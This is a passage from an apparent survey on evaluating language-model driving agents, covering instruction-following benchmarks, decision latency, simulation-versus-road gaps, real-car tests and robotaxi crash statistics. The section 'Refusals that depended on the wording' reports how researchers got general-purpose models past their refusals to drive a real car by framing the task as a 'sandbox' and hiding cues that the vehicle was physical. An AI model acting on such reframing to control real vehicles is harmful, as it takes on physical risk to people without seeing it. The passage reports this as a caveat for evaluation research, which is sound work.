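- longer programmes, such as visiting two places in a given order

The individual success rate is the share of all instructions that the agent carries out. The paired success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out both instructions. If each pair consists of one instruction to turn left and one to go straight, an agent that always turns left scores 50% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

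The CARLA part has 64 pairs, each in three wordings, which makes 384 drives per agent. The last column of the table uses looser criteria.

| Agent | Individual success | Paired success | Paired success, looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.8% | 0% | 3.1% |
| OneVL | 0.5% | 0% | 3.7% |
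| Impromptu-VLA | 0.3% | 0% | 6.3% |

You et al. emphasise that 93.2% of the successful drives had no successful partner. This figure is less informative than it seems because only 118 of the 2,304 drives succeeded, or about 5%. If success on one instruction were unrelated to success on the other, about 95% of successes would lack a successful partner.

The strict criteria explain some of the failures. To count as parked, the car must stay within 0.2 metres of the marked space and stand still for three seconds. But the looser criteria do not always require the agent to avoid the alternative behaviour, so they can overstate how well it follows instructions. Some agents received the instruction through an adapter or drove in a kind of world they had not trained on. The results therefore apply to each complete system, including its adapter and controller.

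The reconstructed scenes give clearer evidence that some agents ignore instructions. You et al. built 30 pairs in AlpaSim, with one wording each. Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road in its 60 drives, and it covered 97% of the reference distance, but it completed none of the pairs. In a typical pair, its positions in the two drives differed by 0.15 metres on average. In pairs about speed, its speeds typically differed by 0.21 km/h, far too little to satisfy both instructions.

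SimLingo reacted much more, with typical differences of 2.6 metres and 3.5 km/h. It also completed the only successful pair among the eight agents, following one instruction to drive at 3–7 km/h and another to drive at 8–12 km/h. It seems to respond to instructions but carry them out inaccurately.

Results also depended on the wording. No agent completed both halves of a CARLA pair in all three wordings. SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 CARLA instructions in at least one wording, but only 6 in all three. Tasks with several stages were harder still. In 504 drives, no agent visited places in order, followed an "if occupied, park elsewhere" instruction or returned to a place it had to remember.

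Each agent drove with only one random seed, so You and colleagues do not claim that the language caused the successes. An evaluator who repeats the test should use several seeds and include a drive with no instruction, to show what the agent does by default.

### Unsafe and impossible instructions

Language2Drive scores unsafe or impossible requests separately, in six CARLA cases. Two are requests to park in an occupied space. The other four are requests to overtake dangerously, follow less than a second behind another car, break the speed limit and cut in unsafely. Depending on the case, the correct response is to refuse, do something safe instead or carry out a limited version of the request. The scores depend only on how the car moves, because the agents cannot answer the passenger.

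| Agent | Drove safely | Did the forbidden thing | Gave the right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 of 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| OneVL | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 of 6 | 1 | 0 |

All three correct responses were refusals. SimLingo never did the forbidden thing but drove unsafely in every case, so an evaluator needs both columns. Six cases are too few to rank the agents, and an agent that ignores its passenger could look like one that refuses. A better test would pair each unsafe request with a similar harmless one, such as parking in the same space when it is empty. This would also show how often an agent refuses without good reason.

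### When writing text helps

Ling and colleagues tested whether reasoning text improves driving by running SimLingo with and without its written reasoning, several times on every Bench2Drive route. The text clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, clearly worsened it on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the remaining 61.8%. The agent succeeded on 66.9% of routes with text at nearly every step and on 69.6% without any text. The gap is about six routes, so the overall effect could be zero.

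BLUE's added network turned on text generation in only 21% of steps, which gave a success rate of 76.2%. Choosing the steps at random gave at most 71.0%, so the network had learned something about when text is useful.

Turning language on only for complicated routes gave a success rate of just 71.4%, although language should help most in complicated scenes if it provides common sense for difficult situations. When language helps seems to depend on the model. The success rate was 71.6% when Ling and colleagues controlled SimLingo's writing with a network trained for another VLA, CriticVLA.

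BLUE did not help much with unfamiliar situations either. It succeeded on 59.0% of Fail2Drive's changed routes, and SimLingo succeeded on 55.0%, a difference that could be chance with 100 routes. BevAD, which contains no language model, reached 68.7%. Two planners that also use LiDAR, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, reached 70.7% and 75.0%. Their Bench2Drive Driving Scores of 95.0 and 96.3 are also higher than those of LinkVLA and BLUE.

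This experiment tests only the effect of writing the text. SimLingo uses the same language model when it skips the text, so it keeps any benefit from the model's earlier training.

### What a slow answer costs

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a correct decision can still be unsafe if it comes too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres every second.

In the stopped-truck example, with *v* = 15 metres per second and 40 metres to the truck, a car that keeps its speed while the agent takes *t* seconds to decide must then brake at

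*v*² / (2 × (40 − *vt*))

to stop in time. The table applies this to the times that Ling and colleagues report for four agents, and to the 2.30 seconds that Cercola and colleagues report for Alpamayo 1.5 when it generates six paths.

| Agent | Time per decision | Distance at 50 km/h | Braking needed for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 0.55 s | 7.6 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| HiP-AD (no language model) | 0.80 s | 11.1 m | 4.0 m/s² |
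| SimLingo | 1.40 s | 19.4 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2.30 s | 31.9 m | 20.5 m/s² |
| CriticVLA | 3.42 s | 47.6 m | Hits the truck before deciding |

Alpamayo 1.5 would also hit the truck, since even a dry road allows braking at only about 8 metres per second squared. The real delay can be longer, because the truck may come into view just after the agent has taken its images, in which case the agent detects it only in the next decision. In the worst case, SimLingo would need two full cycles, or 2.8 seconds, and the car would travel 42 metres in that time.

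These times are only a rough guide to performance in a car. Ling and colleagues' times match the total running time per simulated step, so they may include time spent running the simulator. An onboard computer may also be slower than the one used for the test. Delay matters less when nothing new happens, since a car can keep following a plan that covers several seconds.

CARLA usually pauses while the agent computes, which hides all of this. SimLingo's simulated world ran at 3.6% of real speed, so one second of driving took 28 seconds to compute. Because of the pause, every decision used current images, and the agent made 20 decisions per simulated second. On a road, SimLingo would make fewer than one per second, because each takes 1.4 seconds. Some tests limit how often the agent decides but don't measure how long each decision takes. For example, Language2Drive calls several of its models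 once per simulated second, but You and colleagues did not measure delay.

An average time can also hide slow steps. BLUE is fast on average because it usually skips the text. If writing takes as long as it does in SimLingo, a step with text takes 1.4 seconds and a step without it about 0.3. The slow steps are the ones in which BLUE's network predicts that text will help, so a delay there may do more harm than the average suggests.

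An evaluator should therefore report:

- the hardware, and how many paths the agent generates per decision
- the median time from image to command, the slowest 1% and the maximum
- whether the simulator pauses, and how often the agent decides in simulated time
- the score with the simulator paused and with the clock running

To account for the agent's computing time, the evaluator can keep the car on its previous plan until the new one is ready, using delays measured on the hardware intended for the car. AlpaSim's competition expects a new plan every tenth of a second, which gives developers a reason to keep the delay short. A faster computer or shorter text might help an agent that scores well only when the simulator is paused while it computes, but won't help one that also fails with the simulator paused.

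## Checking whether a score carries over to other tests and to a real car

A benchmark score is most useful if it predicts how well the agent drives on other benchmarks and on a real road. It may not, because agents tend to do best in the simulator their developers used. Evaluators can check whether two benchmarks agree using only published scores, but comparing a score with real driving requires a car, a safety driver and a lot of time.

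### Agreement between benchmarks

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026), researchers at Bosch pair published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for the eight planners they found with scores on both.

| Planner | PDMS | Rank | Driving Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
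| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a planner's two ranks and *n* is the number of planners, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. The two benchmarks rank 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. The other three pairs are all among the ten formed by the five planners with the highest PDMS, so PDMS is less reliable for comparing good planners with similar scores.

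Displacement error was a much worse predictor of Driving Score. For seven planners, the study reports a correlation of −0.36 between the two, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with a better score, but the seven pairs of figures printed in the paper give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found a weak link between offline and online results, weaker than earlier studies had reported. It proposes a measure based on the model's uncertainty, which improved the correlation by more than 13%.

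The Bosch researchers then correlated the parts of PDMS with the Driving Score. Progress had the highest correlation (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding at-fault collisions (0.45). All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little to rank them by, and removing one planner, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that collisions matter less than progress.

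SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but falls from third place to fifth on Bench2Drive. The study attributes this to overly cautious driving, which loses points for slowness and timeouts. The figures only partly support this explanation. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which overtake SafeDrive, have lower progress scores on NAVSIM (82.3 and 81.8, against 84.3). The Driving Scores also follow the newer rules, which count slow driving separately. Chance may have contributed, because the same model's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

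Eight planners are enough to show that a poor PDMS usually goes with a poor Driving Score, but the correlation of 0.90 has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. The planners differ in their sensors and image networks, and most scores come from a single run. Developers also normally retrain a design for each benchmark, so the comparison is between designs rather than finished agents. None of the eight contains a language model. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two VLAs with scores on both benchmarks, rank in opposite orders on them.

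An improvement may not carry over even to another city within the same benchmark. Huang, Wan and colleagues (*Keep or Roll Back?*, 2026) repeatedly retrained a planner that doesn't use a language model and tested each new version on NAVSIM scenes from Boston, which they had left out of the retraining. In one set of runs, 15 retrained versions did worse in Boston, although 8 of them had improved on scenes from the cities used for retraining. A developer who tested only in those cities would have kept those 8.

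### Where a simulation and a road can differ

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six parts, any of which can be real or simulated. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | Possible difference at the stopped truck |
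|---|---|
| Scenario (road, light and weather) | The real road is wet, and the simulated one is dry. |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers in the left lane make room, and real ones do not. |
| Sensing | Low sun washes out the truck in the real camera image. |
| Localisation | The real car's position estimate is a metre off, which puts the truck in the wrong lane. |
| Vehicle dynamics | The real brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, and the car travels another 4.5 metres. |
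| Computing hardware | The onboard computer takes a second longer to plan, and the car travels another 15 metres. |

These differences can cause two kinds of error. False confidence means the agent passes in simulation but fails in reality. For example, a slow agent may stop safely behind the truck in CARLA, which pauses while the agent computes, but hit the truck on a real road. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, such as braking hard for a smeared patch in a reconstructed image. False confidence is more dangerous, because false alarms mostly waste engineers' time. However, a developer who trains the agent to ignore smeared patches could also make it worse at noticing real obstacles.

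*DecoupleGS* (2026) measured the sensing part of the gap between simulation and reality by giving UniAD real images and then rendered images of the same drives. UniAD's displacement error was 0.76 metres with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres with images from four simulators. Its shortest time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds, so rendering made the same planner look more dangerous. The paper's own simulator came closest to the real images, so an independent comparison would be useful.

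Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, for example with more realistic images or traffic. Only 61 report measurements from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Three studies cover all four.

More realistic images do not necessarily make the test more accurate. They help only if they change how the agent drives, and if that changes whether it passes. A study that reports only image quality does not show whether either change happens. Even a study that measures several families of differences may not have checked whether one difference causes another.

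Just three of the 235 studies test agents that reason with a language model or another foundation model. The search covered only peer-reviewed publications, so it missed any research on vision-language-action models that had appeared only as preprints.

### One steering model on a street and in two simulations

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same driving model in reality and in simulation. The model, DAVE-2, is a small network that turns a front-camera image into a steering angle, and it has no language model. It steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars, while a separate controller kept the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and ran DAVE-2 there, first with CARLA's ordinary images and then with images from a neural reconstruction of the real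 street.

| | Real street | CARLA images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance completed | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | not measured | 67.3% |

With ordinary CARLA images, the car left the road twice and crashed once. All three failures were false alarms, because the model had no trouble on the real street. The road layout and the car's simulated physics were the same in both simulations, so the images must have caused most of the problem.

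How well driving in the reconstructed images matches real driving depends on what counts as a pass. If the car only has to reach the end of the street, the simulated and real results agree completely. If it must also stay in the corridor, all the real runs still pass, but the simulated car was outside the corridor for two thirds of the way, by about half a metre on average.

The real car never failed, so the experiment could reveal only false alarms, meaning failures in simulation that did not occur on the road. It also covered only one street, which had supplied the images for the reconstruction, and the simulation contained no moving traffic.

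### General-purpose models in a real car

In DrivingBench, published in September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a car park. The 127-metre course had one left turn, two right turns and a finish zone for parking. The car ran a modified version of openpilot, which only carried out the models' steering and speed commands.

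Each model had three tools. The first returned camera images and the car's speed and steering. The second let the model choose a steering value, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The third stopped the car. A new command replaced the current one, and when a command ran out, the car braked. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and ended the attempt if the car left the course.

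Each model got up to three attempts in a single conversation, and the researchers asked it to reflect on its mistakes after each failure. The table shows how much of the course each model completed and how long it typically took to issue a driving command after its previous tool call.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
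| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, averaging about 1.6 km/h. A person would need less than a minute. Still, it was the first time in such a test that a general-purpose model, probably with no special training for driving, had steered a real car around a whole course.

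The car kept moving while the models computed. It typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image that Astra received and the start of its next command. At 15 metres per second, the car would travel 74 metres during Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds, far more than the 40 metres to the stopped truck.

Delay also made steering harder. Claude Fable 5.1 never sent a new command before the previous one ran out, so the car kept stopping. The steering motor takes about 4.0 seconds to complete most of a change when the car starts from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when it is rolling.

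However, speed does not explain the ranking, since GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as fast as Astra and did worst. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misidentified which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Sol had treated the colours of the cones as marking the two sides. It identified this mistake in its reflection and wrote that it would ignore the colours, but then drove to almost the same place and failed again. After its first attempt, Astra planned shorter, slower movements and kept to that plan.

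### Refusals that depended on the wording

While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing the test, Astra often refused to drive, but Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra sometimes drove even when the prompt described a real Corolla, but it consistently refused when the prompt included an instruction to trust the tool's output and that output identified the car as a physical vehicle.

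When the researchers told Astra that a licensed driver was ready to brake and that the car had already completed more than ten supervised runs, it refused earlier, before using any tool. When they told it to call tools without deliberating, it drove in none of 16 conversations. Some models did drive when told the task was a simulation, but only until they inferred from the images that the car was real.

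In the final version, the tools reported only basic information such as speed and steering, the software had "sandbox" in its name, and the prompt described the task in practical terms. All four models then drove on every attempt.

The results may not apply to real use, because the wording that got the models to drive also drew less attention to the physical risk, and a model might drive differently when that risk is obvious. An evaluator should use the wording planned for the real product, count refusals as results, and publish the prompts that failed as well as the one that worked.

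### How far the cone course can be generalised

Each model had only one independent trial, because later attempts built on earlier ones in the same conversation. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The scores also depend on the scoring rule, which counted progress only while the car was within 4 metres of the centre of the course. With a limit of 3 metres, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%.

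The equipment contributed to some failures. The car's turning radius was about 16 metres at the steering angle it typically reached, so late corrections often could not work. The prompt also gave the time for a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 metre per second as about 60 seconds, but the measured radius implies about 25 seconds. Each model ran in its own vendor's agent software, which may have affected its speed and behaviour.

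The course had no other traffic, and the model could not command speeds above 12.6 km/h. There was no simulated version of the course, so the experiment could not test whether simulator scores carry over to a real car. Rebuilding the car park in CARLA, with the same tools and a clock that keeps running while the model computes, would make that comparison possible.

### Road tests of VLAs

Two studies from November 2026 tested ReCogDrive both in simulation and on a real vehicle. Huang and colleagues tested whether an improvement on NAVSIM carries over to the road. Reinforcement learning had raised ReCogDrive's PDMS from 86.1 to 90.4. Huang and colleagues installed the versions from before and after this training in an electric van and ran them one after the other, in random order, along a 144-metre route with a left curve. The safety driver did not know which version was driving. The score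 was the share of the route completed before the safety driver had to intervene or the van got stuck.

The improved version got further in all six pairs of drives. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, so the ranking probably carried over, at least for this curve. But neither version completed the curve, even though the test speed was limited to 4 metres per second (14.4 km/h). A PDMS of 90 therefore did not mean that ReCogDrive could drive the van around an ordinary bend. Planners with good NAVSIM scores also fail many turns in closed-loop simulators. The van's unfamiliar camera may have made the curve harder, although the researchers converted its images to match NAVSIM's front camera.

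In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained ReCogDrive to handle a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They built the training data by adding the pedestrian and the vehicle to reconstructed nuScenes scenes. In an open-loop test on new scenes, the share of collision-free results rose from 39% to 77%. On a real vehicle, with no extra training on real driving, safe passages rose from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5.

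The gap is in the same direction in both settings, but five passages per version are very few. If training had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. In the simulated scenes, the model had mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, and it still braked only weakly once the pedestrian appeared.

When the researchers trained the model only on scenes with a pedestrian, it avoided collisions 94% of the time, but only because it braked indiscriminately. A road test therefore also needs to include harmless situations.

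The two studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, so another laboratory should repeat them. Their simulated scenes came from existing datasets rather than the places where the vehicles drove, so the studies can show whether an improvement carries over, but not whether a simulator correctly predicts the result of a particular drive.

### Combining simulated and road results

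If simulated and real results vary together, evaluators can use cheap simulations to make an estimate from a few road drives more precise. In *Sim2Val* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues do this with a statistical method called control variates. They run the simulator on the same scenes as the road drives and on many additional scenes. The estimate is

road average + β × (simulated average on the additional scenes − simulated average on the paired scenes)

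where β is a number that depends on how closely the two kinds of result are related. Suppose a car stops 6 metres behind the truck on average in 20 track runs. The simulator gives an average of 5 metres for the same runs and 5.5 metres for 500 others. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 6 + (5.5 − 5) = 6.5 metres. The simulator's absolute error cancels out, because only the difference between its two averages counts.

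With *n* paired scenes, *k* additional ones and a correlation of *r* between simulated and real results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − *r*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, tested this on real drives through 138 junctions, with 781 additional simulations. NVIDIA has since said that the simulations came from AlpaSim. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with road data alone would have taken 807 drives. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator was almost no help.

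This method estimates averages, so a precise result can still miss rare crashes. If none of the road drives ends in a crash, evaluators can't use the data to check how well simulated crashes match real ones. The junction tests also used the same driving system in simulation and on the road. Evaluators can't assume the correlation would be as high for a VLA, which may react differently to rendered images than to real ones.

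Another approach is to decide first whether the simulator is accurate enough to use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the simulator is accurate enough is 0.83, below the required 0.95. Because the rate is lower in simulation, relying on it could give false confidence. Even equal rates would not be enough to show that the simulator is accurate, since the near misses could occur in different scenarios.

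### A study that would settle the question

For a particular agent, the most direct test is to predict individual road results from simulation and then check the predictions. *DriveE2E* explains why this is difficult on public roads: other road users never repeat their movements exactly, and staging dangerous traffic would put people at risk. A closed track with soft dummy vehicles avoids both problems, although it can't reproduce all of normal traffic. For the stopped truck, the study could work like this:

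1. The researchers fix the agent's weights, prompt, controller and onboard computer, and change nothing afterwards.
2. They choose a range of approach speeds, distances and lighting conditions, including cases near the agent's limits and cases with no truck in the lane.
3. They rebuild the track in the simulator, with the measured braking delay, road grip and computing time. They adjust the simulator using separate practice runs.
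4. They simulate every case several times and publish a prediction of "pass" or "fail" for each.
5. They drive the cases on the track in random order, with a safety driver who does not know the predictions, and repeat some of them to see how often the real result changes by itself.

Publishing the predictions first prevents the researchers from adjusting the simulator until it matches. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the full table of passes and failures in both settings. Here is an invented result for 60 cases:

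| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 45 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 6 |

Simulation and track agree in 51 of 60 cases (85%), only slightly more than the 49 (82%) that a program would get right by always predicting "pass". The simulator found only 6 of the 11 failures on the track. The other five are cases of false confidence, and they make up 10% of the cases that passed in simulation. Another four cases are false alarms, which failed in simulation but passed on the track.

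Eleven failures are also too few to reliably estimate the share that the simulator found. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 83%. Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would require nearly 100 real failures, or more than 500 track runs at the failure rate in this example. Choosing more cases near the agent's limits would reduce the number of runs needed, but the results would then apply only to similarly difficult cases.

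If simulation and track results disagree, researchers can look for the cause by replacing one simulated part at a time with a real one. They might first run the agent on camera images recorded on the track, then let it drive the real car with a simulated truck. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a similar series of set-ups with a small model vehicle, from pure software to fully real driving. If the agent stops the real car for a simulated truck but hits the dummy on the track, the brakes are probably not the cause, and the researchers should check the camera images first.

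## What a claim of safety on real roads requires

Deaths and serious injuries on the road are so rare that a few hundred tests would probably contain none, even in a simulator that predicted every drive correctly. To claim that a car is safe, a developer has to estimate how often it will crash, usually before it has driven far enough for anyone to measure the rate directly.

### The arithmetic of rare events

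Suppose an agent fails on each route with probability *p*, and the result on one route does not affect the others. The chance that it completes *n* routes without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a perfect record, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large *n* the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

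A perfect run on Bench2Drive's 220 routes is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/220, or 1.4% per route. Each route is about 150 metres long, so that could mean one failure every 11 km. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 60 different variants without a failure to support the claim that an agent handles the stopped truck at least 95% of the time.

A claim about deaths requires far more driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.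 All the companies with permits in California together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

RAND gives a slightly higher rate for 2015, 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to 267 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives more recent rates for human drivers in city traffic around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to these rates and compares the resulting distances with one run through Bench2Drive, about 33 km (20.5 miles).

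| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Bench2Drive runs of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (RAND's 2016 figure) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 13 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million | 6.6 million |
| Involvement in an injury crash | 1.49 | 2.0 million | 98,000 |
| Involvement in any police-reported crash | 4.06 | 0.74 million | 36,000 |

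The first two rates differ partly because the second counts every driver involved and leaves out freeways. The last column compares only distances, because repeating the same 220 routes adds no new situations.

These distances also assume a perfect record. A car as safe as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

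Showing that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Driving 5 billion miles would lead to about 54 deaths at the human rate and about 43 at a rate 20% lower. Chance alone can easily shift the second number by 11, so a shorter test could not distinguish the two rates.

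For a 50% improvement, the same calculation gives about 500 million miles, while the paper cites a Volvo estimate of 5 billion. The result depends heavily on the statistical model. The paper criticises the earlier estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

Software changes can also require new evidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. A language-model agent may get new weights several times a year, so its developer may have to start collecting evidence again after an update.

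### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for their injury crashes to be measured directly. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows Waymo's reported results for surface streets, with counts calculated from its published differences and percentages.

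| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the safety agency NHTSA, whoever was at fault.
2. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
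3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
4. It raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

Robotaxi and human crash rates both have to count vehicles involved, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's per-vehicle rate with the one-per-200-mile figure would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

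Chance explains little of the difference in injury crashes. Waymo had 183 of them, which puts the reduction between about 79% and 85% if the human rate is treated as exact. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because without it the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments, where the reduction is also 82%, so the correction cannot explain the overall result.

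Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out an earlier version of the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Most of the data are public, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

Teoh and colleagues approached the reporting problem differently, by reading descriptions of 977 incidents involving self-driving vehicles from several companies and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After excluding incidents such as scrapes in car parks, they judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 were, or might be, serious enough to report.

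Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, although this figure is based on only 14 crashes. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the 68% to about 67%.

Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes. The result most relevant to the stopped truck is that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. That figure is also based on two crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 63% to 98%.

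Some of the advantage may come from how and where the cars drive. Nearly half the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but 8% of the human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no mileage for each type of road. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

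Waymo's driving record is still too short to show whether its rate of fatal crashes differs from that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash, but at the human rate Waymo would have had only about one in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six, and even if Waymo had been involved in only two, the difference would not be clear. Waymo also acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

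Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by calling for judgements based on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. But most other companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a comparable crash rate.

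Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo's system in the areas where it operates. The record covers many software versions, and the cars can contact remote staff for help in unusual situations. A different developer's VLA would need its own record, even if it drove the same streets.

### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

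According to the filing, the software may not have recognised the zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions near the construction site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo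 also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

Nobody was hurt in these events, so they would not have raised Waymo's injury rate even if the comparison had included freeways. An evaluator who tracks incursions into closed lanes can find a dangerous pattern much earlier than one who waits for crashes.

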